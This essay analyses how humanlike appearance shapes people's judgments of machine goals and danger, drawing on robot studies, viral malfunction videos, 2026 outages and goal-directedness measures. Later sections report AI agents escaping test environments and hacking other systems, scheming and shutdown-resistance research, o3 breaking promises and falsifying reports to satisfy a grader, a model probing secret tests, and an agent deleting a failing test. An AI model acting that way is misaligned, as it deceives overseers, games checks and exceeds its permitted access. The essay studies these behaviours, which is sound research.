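These results conflict less than they seem to, because "danger" meant something different in almost every study. A human appearance most consistently increases fears about identity and relationships, as one would expect, since looking human blurs the boundary between people and machines. It increased fears about jobs and safety only when an android could supposedly outperform people. In the financial experiment, the danger was losing money on a bad recommendation, so a person could consider the advice very risky while thinking the chatbot was incompetent rather than malicious.

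The degree of likeness also matters. Perceived damage rises mostly between humanoids and androids, much as suspicion jumped with Geminoid in the research on phantom costs. Bingaman and colleagues deliberately chose personal robots that were not human enough to be unsettling, which may be partly why the pictures had so little effect. The evidence that a human shape frightens people is therefore mostly about near-perfect copies, which few people will ever meet. It gives much less support to the idea that people are too afraid of humanoids with metal limbs and a blank visor.

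The machine's task may matter too, as Waytz and colleagues suggested. People can take human qualities in an adviser or a car as a sign of the competence they want, but see a rival in a humanlike machine that can beat people at tennis and chess. This would also explain why the same friendly chatbot could seem safer to a novice looking for help than to an investor wary of a sales pitch. The explanation is still a guess, because no experiment here gave the same machine different tasks while also varying how human it looked.

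### Software and robots side by side

A few researchers have compared reactions to a robot and to something without a physical body, though none tested exactly this claim. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), disabled students rated a disembodied agent as 1.21 points less disturbing than a robot. This fits the claim, but the robot's average was only 3.6, near the middle of the scale, and students with mobility difficulties found the disembodied agent about a point more disturbing than the robot. The ratings also measured how disturbing the machines seemed, which can differ from how dangerous they seemed.

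*Does the Goal Matter?* (2021), an experiment on whether people copy the facial expressions of artificial agents, points the other way. Participants found a virtual agent more threatening than a robot they saw on video, though all the threat ratings were low. The virtual agent had a face, so the result doesn't show that faceless software seems more threatening than a robot. Participants also felt that the virtual agent was more present than the robot on video, and this may matter more to how threatening a machine seems than whether it has a physical body.

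The study that comes closest to matching machines on ability is a doctoral dissertation by Grundke, who had 104 people work with the robot NAO and later repeated the experiment online with 589 people and a simulated AI. The results supported the idea that people feel their status is threatened when a machine does job-related tasks better than humans can. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require a robot. But the two experiments also differed in setting and participants, so they are a poor basis for judging which machine people found more threatening. Losing status is also a different worry from being harmed.

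Holbrook and colleagues had a humanoid and a text-based machine give people the same advice about missile strikes, but they measured trust. None of these researchers compared how dangerous a humanoid and a faceless program seem when both can do the same things, and no other published study appears to have either. Two parts of the claim therefore rest on comparisons between different robots, on descriptions of software with no robot for comparison, and on measures of unease, status or trust.

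A fair comparison is hard to set up because a body changes what a machine can do. A humanoid can push someone down the stairs, while a trading program can act on thousands of accounts at once. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a harm that doesn't require a body. They might describe a household humanoid and a budgeting program that run the same software and have the same access to a family's bank account, then ask how likely each is to empty it. If people were more worried about the robot, its body would probably be the reason.

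## Public reactions to robot videos and to incidents with software

Public reactions to real events are less artificial than experiments, because no researcher chose the machine or the question, but they lack a control group. When a humanoid robot alarms people online, there is rarely a matching video of a faceless machine doing the same thing. The record is also selective, since a robot that flails attracts far more viewers than one that works normally, and journalists tend to quote the most colourful comments. Such cases can therefore show that a reaction occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is or whether the machine's body caused it.

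### Spot and Atlas

In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) had 160 people each watch one of five YouTube clips, chosen at random. Two clips showed Boston Dynamics' dog-like robot Spot, and two showed its humanoid robot Atlas. One clip of each robot showed it demonstrating its abilities, and the other showed a person hitting or pushing it while it tried to do something. The fifth clip showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

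The researchers expected people to see more mind in Atlas because of its human shape, but they found the opposite.

| Average rating | Spot | Atlas | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 3.09 | Not compared |
| Experience (1 to 7) | 2.06 | 1.57 | Not compared |
| Consciousness (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 2.72 | Not compared |
| Discomfort with robots (1 to 9) | 4.64 | 4.22 | 3.13 |
| Hopes for AI (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.31 | 4.85 |

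Küster and colleagues conclude that behaviour matters more than appearance, and suggest that people were impressed when Spot opened a door. Spot and Atlas differed in both body and behaviour, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. The two clips of Spot are more useful because they show the same body. People thought Spot was more conscious in the clip where nobody was attacking it, so something other than its body affected their ratings. People's fondness for dogs may also have raised Spot's ratings.

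The discomfort scale included "dangerous", "scary" and "aggressive", but also "strange" and "awkward". Both Boston Dynamics robots, Spot and Atlas, scored higher on it than the Roomba, so a robot doesn't need a human shape to unsettle people. Viewers' overall concern about AI did not differ significantly by which robot they had watched. On the individual questions, those who had watched Spot or Atlas worried more about AI taking jobs than those who had watched the Roomba. They also worried more about losing control of AI, but that difference fell just short of significance.

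The human shape seems to have mattered more for sympathy. On a scale where 1 meant "definitely wrong", people rated the treatment of Atlas at 3.13 and the treatment of Spot at 3.91, although the difference was no longer quite significant after the researchers controlled for participants' gender. Spot has also drawn sympathy. One viewer wrote "Poor Spot!" after Boston Dynamics released footage in 2015 of people kicking it.

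### Two robots that thrashed

In May 2025 a video spread of a humanoid robot going out of control during a test. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the robot was hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory when it suddenly began to swing its arms. Two engineers dodged the blows, and one of them switched it off. Nobody was hurt. The robot appeared to be a Unitree H1, a Chinese model that is about as tall as an adult man and weighs 47 kilograms.

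Thousands of people commented. Notebookcheck's *Robot goes berserk* quotes one comment, "Skynet is online", a reference to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another commenter blamed people, writing that there are "no bad robots, only bad programmers". Some press coverage also implied intent. *Humanoid robot goes on 'attack' in chilling viral video* (Schmidbauer, 2025) called the episode a "rampage".

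The cause remains uncertain. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether holding the robot by the head may have made it register a fall and move violently to regain its balance. New Atlas got this information from a YouTube channel, and Unitree had not confirmed it. Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* gives a similar explanation, citing unnamed engineers and experts, while heise online considers an error in the code likely.

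If the tether was to blame, viewers who saw a purpose in the robot's movements were partly right. The movements would have been directed at staying upright rather than hitting anyone, so the viewers' mistake was mainly about which goal the robot had, not whether it had one. They were also right to see danger, because a machine with joints that powerful could have seriously injured the engineers whatever the reason for its movements.

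A similar video from July 2025 is easy to confuse with this one. In *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, Ngo (2025) reports that another H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground. (Futurism identifies the robot as a G1, a different Unitree model.) The robot belonged to REK, an American company that stages robot fights. Cix Liv of REK wrote that it had "completely lost his mind" and asked people to make the video go viral to help pay for repairs. Liv then attributed the thrashing to the team running a program for controlling the robot's whole body while its feet were off the ground. Some people wondered whether the video was a publicity stunt.

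Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) reports that observers thought this robot was fighting to escape its harness. It also describes an H1 that lurched towards a crowd at a Chinese festival in February 2025. Some viewers suggested that the robot had picked out a person as a threat, though it had more likely tripped over part of a barrier. There was an earlier example in 2023, when a warehouse robot collapsed at a trade show. Social media posts claimed that it had decided to stop working, which its maker, Agility Robotics, denied, as Swann (2023) explains in *Do robots get tired of working, too?*

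These cases show that people describe malfunctioning humanoids as if the robots had motives, but are weaker evidence that people believe they do. Someone who writes "Skynet is online" may be frightened or may be joking about the Terminator films. Even Liv, who knew exactly what had gone wrong, wrote about the robot as if it had a mind.

The cases also don't show that the human shape was responsible. All of these robots moved suddenly without a visible cause, which can make even a triangle look alive. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, thinks the shape matters. He argues in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can, while a robot arm making the same moves may just seem "cool". This is his impression, not an experimental result, and it concerns the abilities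 people attribute to robots rather than the goals.

Fear is only one common reaction. Most of the incidents in Popular Science's review of 2025 are humanoids falling over, and people found many of them funny. Someone who has watched a dozen humanoids collapse on stage may underestimate the next one.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase's payments, several Apple services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency. On 13 November, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the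 stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI or agents. In a separate incident, hackers breached an unclassified system at the CIA.

Many people suspected AI anyway. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, called AI the "chief suspect". Sabin (2026) reports in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that when flights stopped, people quickly assumed an AI tool the FAA was introducing was involved. The blogger Coleman (2026), in *The Airports Went Dark*, believed AI caused part of the trouble but admitted having no proof. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes listed an "AI takeover" among the disasters that might strike on 17 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*.

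These reactions suggest that people can be too suspicious of faceless systems as well as not suspicious enough. But only those who feared an AI takeover were clearly attributing a goal to AI. People who blamed a new tool for grounding flights may just have thought it was badly made.

People were clearly looking for an agent behind the failures, but often they had a human one in mind. A stranded traveller told Sullivan (2026), in *Could everything be broken?*, that countries now fight wars by shutting down airspace or power grids. A fabricated statement attributed to the head of JPMorgan Chase encouraged speculation about Russian and North Korean hackers. Even the Facebook video suggested that somebody had scheduled the disaster on purpose.

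The timing of the speculation fits the idea that people look for minds when something important has no simple explanation. According to figures Sabin reports from PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day of Microsoft's outage, and almost one post in five offered an alternative to the official account. Some of the increase may reflect more people posting as the disruption went on.

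Posts are also a poor guide to what the public thinks. PeakMetrics estimated that bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. Bots were common in ordinary discussion too. During an outage at the software company Workday, they wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the others. If these estimates are right, people still wrote most of the conspiracy posts, so the bot activity is a weak reason to dismiss the theories as artificial.

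Polls avoid the problem of bots, but readers can learn little about AI from the published headline figures. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks. The two-thirds who thought outages had become more frequent had some basis for this, because Sabin cites data showing more outages that week than in any other week of the previous year. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% thought the failures were no coincidence. Rasmussen Reports presents this as suspicion of a plan, but respondents could also have thought that the failures shared a technical cause.

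People who blamed AI for the failures were partly right about its role, even if no AI system had attacked anything or malfunctioned. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in widely used software, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this work had caused the NSA's outage, and Mathis cites experts who thought it had caused most of the failures.

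The suspicion may also have been more about the companies than their software. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, thinks AI probably didn't directly ground the flights, but blames the technology industry for the public's refusal to believe this. Coleman likewise accused the people who run these systems of hiding part of the story. People who distrust a company may suspect its products whether or not they have a face.

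### Agents that got out of test environments

People suspected AI of causing the outages without evidence. In other incidents in 2026, AI agents did cause harm. Reuters noted in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If people perceive too little threat in faceless software, we would expect the reaction to these agents to have been muted.

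By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argued that EU law did not cover such testing because of an exemption for research. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

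This is only indirect evidence about perceived threat. Regulators have legal duties and expert staff, and may investigate a company whether or not its software seems frightening. The Commission's questions were about how the companies controlled their agents, and someone could ask that without thinking the agents had goals of their own.

Reuters, Bloomberg and Euronews also covered the incidents. Some of the coverage was about how people behaved. Coleman cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew about the first breach for weeks before telling anyone. A cover-up is a familiar story about people, and it can hold readers' attention even if they have no view about what the software was doing.

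The public's reaction to the incidents is harder to judge. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. These figures suggest that many people were concerned, but the question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how much the incidents contributed. Coleman did take the incidents seriously, and used them to argue that AI could be behind the November outages.

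There appears to be no published poll on how dangerous people thought these agents were or what they thought the agents were trying to do. The incidents are evidence against the strong claim that faceless software causes no alarm, but without such a poll they can't show whether the alarm was proportionate. Even if the robot videos attracted more comments, that might be because a thrashing robot makes good footage, while an intrusion into a computer system leaves nothing to film.

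### How newspapers picture AI

If the news usually illustrates AI with humanoid robots, some people who worry about "AI" may be picturing robots rather than software. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) checked how often the German press uses such images. They examined 818 images from articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines, covering 2019 and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The percentages below are shares of all the objects they counted, since an image could contain several.

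| Object pictured | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

People were the most common subject of the images in both periods, and robots became less common after ChatGPT appeared. The 668 images from the later period contained 67 robots, so at most about one image in ten showed one. Articles on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, seldom pictured robots.

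But most of the people in the images were scientists, managers, artists and others who featured in the articles, not representations of AI. Objects that depicted AI directly made up 37% of the total in 2019 and 23% later, which implies that robots were roughly 40% of these objects at first and 30% later. In the later period, 97% of the robots looked human, so humanoids were still a common way to depict AI directly.

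Other news sources may differ. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues mention an automated analysis of news images from 2015 to 2019 in which robots were the most common type, although they found its data hard to assess. In another study, people appeared in 72% of the *New York Times* images and 85% of those from *China Daily*, but images of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. The German sample also left out television, films and social media, where the videos of thrashing robots spread, and it ended more than a year before the first of those videos appeared.

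## Which attributions are mistaken, and what follows for judging AI risk

Robot videos, outages and surveys show what people attribute to machines, but not what the machines' behaviour warrants.

### What a gap between two ratings leaves open

Suppose researchers give a humanoid robot and a faceless program exactly the same behaviour. People then rate the robot's goal-directedness at 45 out of 100 and the program's at 30. (All of these numbers are invented.) If a body is no evidence of what a machine can do, both machines deserve the same rating, so at least one of the two ratings is wrong. The gap does not show which:

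| Rating both machines deserve | Humanoid, rated 45 | Program, rated 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 too low | 30 too low |
| 40 | 5 too high | 10 too low |
| 20 | 25 too high | 10 too high |

People attribute too much to the humanoid and too little to the program only if the deserved rating lies between 30 and 45. If the deserved rating is 60, the human shape makes people's ratings more accurate because it leads them to take the behaviour more seriously. If it is 20, the program's lack of a body makes their ratings more accurate.

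A body, like eyes, can be a fair clue to ability. Someone who has seen only a few seconds of each machine might therefore reasonably rate one 45 and the other 30, even though the researchers know that the two behave identically.

A few experiments avoid the problem because the researchers fixed the right answer in advance. Krach's four opponents all moved at random, so any participant who sensed a strategy was wrong. Real systems have no such answer. Cicero's agency rating of about 39 out of 100 could be too high or too low, and it isn't clear what that number means for a program that plays Diplomacy. Predictions are easier to check than ratings, and the main proposals for a standard start from predictions.

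### Turning prediction into a number

Dennett holds that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps predict that thing's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula. Its example is a mouse that can tell whether cheese is to its left or right, and then runs one way or the other.

An observer who has no idea what the mouse wants gives each direction a 50% chance. A second observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes. If the mouse runs to the cheese 80% of the time, the second observer does best by giving that direction an 80% chance. Each observer's score is the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores:

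- Second observer: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- First observer: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident.

This calculation doesn't include the mouse's body, so a humanoid and a program that make the same choices, with the same consequences, get the same score. That makes the measure a suitable standard for comparing the two.

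A system's goal-directedness score depends on which outcome the researcher tests. Any system that behaves consistently looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A researcher can also give a program a misleadingly low score by failing to test the outcome it is pursuing, so a low score is not evidence that the program has no goal.

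Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system has that goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simple grid, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded by luck. Similarly, making money in a rising market is weaker evidence that a trading program has the goal of making money. The program's owner also could not calculate a score from past trades alone, because the method requires trying different ways of acting in the same environment.

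### Separating effort from ability

A system can pursue a goal as hard as it can and still fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

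In one task, the researchers asked a model to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had some random error. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but actually averages 16. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. The researchers estimated what each model could have achieved by testing its measuring skill separately and simulating 10,000 towers.

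Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then continued with one. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform.

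The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may lack motivation, or may be pursuing another goal, such as giving a short answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly.

The two measures can give the same machine different scores. A clumsy agent that does its best would score 1 on the second measure but could score close to 0 on the first. Whether it is a mistake to call that agent very goal-directed therefore depends on which measure is used.

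Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their example, a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a researcher's chosen model fits the system.

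This is a good reason to doubt that Cicero deserves any single number, but some attributions predict better than others. For example, one Unitree H1 thrashed while hanging from a frame. If it was trying to regain its balance, it should calm down once its feet are on the floor, whereas if it was trying to hit the engineers, it should go after them. We can check which prediction fails without defining either goal exactly.

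### Testing language models

Behaviour can suggest the wrong goal even in a simple setting. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model steer through grids towards a goal square. Some grids contained a useless key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer might think the model wanted the key, but the key seems to have been a distraction.

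Rotating or mirroring the grids did not significantly change the model's behaviour, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than the layout. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans for its next few moves. They argue that such internal evidence is necessary because a system with a different goal might behave well whenever that serves its purpose.

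Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the other half of the intentional stance, attributing beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

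For the most capable language models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Refusing on principle to attribute beliefs to the most capable models therefore means giving up a useful way of predicting them, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. The study provides less evidence about goals, because the instructions supplied those.

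Freire and colleagues stress that successfully predicting a model's behavior by attributing beliefs to it does not prove that it has them. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), changing the context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role, so an attribution that predicts well in one conversation may fail in the next.

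### Are researchers seeing too much?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that AI researchers may be attributing too much to language models. Their subject is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They compare research on it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement about signing chimpanzees faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

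Summerfield and colleagues think that much scheming research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, doesn't make clear what would count as scheming, and uses too many mental terms to describe its results. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a test meant to block bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

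Summerfield and colleagues also object that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In some studies, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to solve a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and sometimes follows the first. They compare this to a model that must recommend one dessert but is also told that another is better, and argue that nobody would see a threat to humanity if its recommendations varied between the two.

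These critics do not dismiss the danger, and they accept some of the evidence. They agree, for example, that OpenAI's o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong opponent. But if their main criticism is right, specialists have been attributing too many goals to software that has no face or body, whereas the claim about software predicts that they would attribute too few.

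### A better-controlled test

A year later, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI answered several of these objections. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

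Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

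The researchers did this with early and late versions of o3 from one training run that included no safety training. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking its promise more often when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave similar results.

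Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no moral content, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions more often followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or leadership. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict was between users and leadership. This makes it unlikely that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

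The study has a control condition and a clear definition, and it reports counts rather than anecdotes. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model should behave, so the models were not copying an example. But the study covers only one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and it does not show how the finished o3 behaved after safety training. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

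Related signs appear in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its score in training.

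A user who had seen the late version of o3 only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty might well conclude that it values honesty, because it kept its promise 91% of the time in those cases. The user would be roughly right about how goal-directed the model is, but wrong about its goal. This error doesn't fit on a scale from attributing too few goals to attributing too many, but it could be the most dangerous one, because the user would trust the model in the situations where its behaviour was about to change.

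### The argument from bias to risk

It is tempting to move from the psychology of cues to a conclusion about AI risk. The argument might run as follows:

1. People judge how threatening something is partly by cues that suggest a hostile agent, such as a face, a body or sudden movement.
2. Faceless software lacks these cues.
3. People do not make up for the missing cues with other information.
4. People therefore underrate the risk from faceless software.

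The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a similar argument about climate change in a 2006 newspaper essay, *If only gay sex caused global warming*. He argued that people evolved to respond to threats that come from someone who intends harm, offend their morals, are immediate and arise suddenly, and that global warming has none of these features. He wrote that it "lacks a mustache", meaning that there is no villain behind it. As evidence, he pointed out that Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody each year, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people.

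Three days after the essay came out, someone forwarded it to a mailing list about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). But the essay supports the first premise less well than it seems to. The moustache stands for a human villain, and the villain's intention is what matters. In notes on one of Gilbert's talks, Zuckerman records the point as "There's no face for global warming", which makes it sound more like a claim about appearance, though anthrax has no face either. The comparison also doesn't prove that people are irrational, because an anthrax attacker can choose another target when the first is well defended.

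Software also fits Gilbert's four features better than the climate does. An agent that breaks a promise or hacks into another company's computers seems to intend something, and it can act suddenly. Many people would also find its behaviour wrong. The second premise therefore holds for a silent trading program but is doubtful for a chatbot that lies. The first premise is also doubtful if it is about bodies, because people rated ordinary humanoids as only slightly more damaging than mechanical robots.

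### What the polls can show

The third premise conflicts with polls in which most people are worried about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share think it should prioritise protecting workers.

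People also worry about harms that involve no hostile agent. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were much more concerned about immediate problems, such as biased decisions, disinformation and job losses, than about AI threatening humanity's survival. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate problems.

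Gilbert's third feature, immediacy, could explain why the distant threat worried people less, or they may have thought it less likely. In either case, people were concerned about a biased hiring program even though it has no face and no wish to harm anyone.

Picturing a victim's face can make people more worried about AI, even if they never picture the machine as a villain. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read a story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Stories about an individual victim raised concern slightly more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because they were more vivid.

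The argument's conclusion could still be true. Most people could be worried but not worried enough, and ratings of 45 and 30 could both be too low. To tell from polls whether people underrate the risk, we would need to know how large it is, and we can't learn that from psychology.

### Danger without goals, and beliefs with causes

Some estimates of the risk don't depend on cues such as faces and eyes. Summerfield and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that scheming is possible in principle. Systems trained by reinforcement learning exploit badly specified goals, their training data are full of examples of people plotting, and agents already set themselves intermediate steps that nobody asked for. These reasons are about how developers build the systems and what the systems can do, so they are equally strong whether or not faces bias the public.

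Much of the danger also doesn't depend on the software having a goal. For example, a person can use an obedient model to design a poison. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model that is capable of harm but fully compliant poses a different order of risk from one inclined to scheme. Their reason is that people can tell the compliant model what to do, but this is reassuring only when the person giving the instructions means well.

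For such dangers, people's failure to attribute goals to software is not a mistake. It could even help by directing their attention to the users and companies responsible.

Explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Someone who fears AI because of the *Terminator* films may still be right, as may someone who feels calm about a trading program because it has no face. But the explanation does affect how much the feeling counts as evidence. If a person would feel equally calm whether or not the program was dangerous, the calm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

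A related mistake is to treat weak evidence as strong because the stakes are high. Summerfield and colleagues reject this, arguing that it encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. High stakes can instead lower the detection threshold, the amount of evidence needed before taking precautions. If missing a real danger would cause serious harm, that can justify precautions even when the danger probably isn't there.

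### Checks that anyone can use

We can notice how a body influences our judgment by imagining the same conduct with and without one. A humanoid robot that leaves its test laboratory, forces the door of the building opposite and searches the filing cabinets would be doing the physical equivalent of what the AI agents did when they got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. If the robot seems far more alarming, some of the extra concern is justified because a robot could injure somebody. But a program could search far more files before anyone noticed, which is a good reason for concern about the software. Any difference in alarm that remains after accounting for such reasons is probably an effect of the body.

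The check also works in the other direction. A factory arm that swung with the same force as the thrashing H1 would be just as dangerous to the engineers, but people might be less likely to call it a rampage. Like the ratings of 45 and 30, this comparison shows that people's reactions are inconsistent, but not which reaction is right.

A suspected goal is easier to check in a situation where it would lead to different behaviour than a more ordinary explanation would. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may be trying to make the tests pass by any means, or it may have judged that the test was out of date. Its owner could write down what each explanation predicts, then give the agent another test that is plainly valid but very hard to pass. Højmark and colleagues used a similar method when they tested cases where the grader's wishes conflicted with the leadership's.

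Danger is easier to judge by capability, access and track record than by appearance. For a household humanoid and a budgeting program, capability means what each has done without hidden help, so a robot's performance at a party doesn't count if somebody was steering it. Access means what each can reach. The robot can reach the stairs and the stove, the program can reach the family's savings, and a robot that also pays the bills can perhaps reach all three. How quickly the family could cut off that access also matters.

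A track record needs a count of attempts as well as failures. A video of one robot falling over, or a story about one chatbot lying, doesn't show how often either happens. A track record also depends on the conditions. The late version of o3 had a good record when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and a terrible one when it believed the opposite. A record that covers only supervised work, where honesty was rewarded, may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in other conditions.

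The family can ask all of this without deciding whether either machine has goals. They lose the same savings whether the program made a rounding error or was seeking higher returns. The difference matters when they try to prevent another loss. Correcting the rounding error should fix the first program, but if the family blocks one risky investment, the second may look for another.
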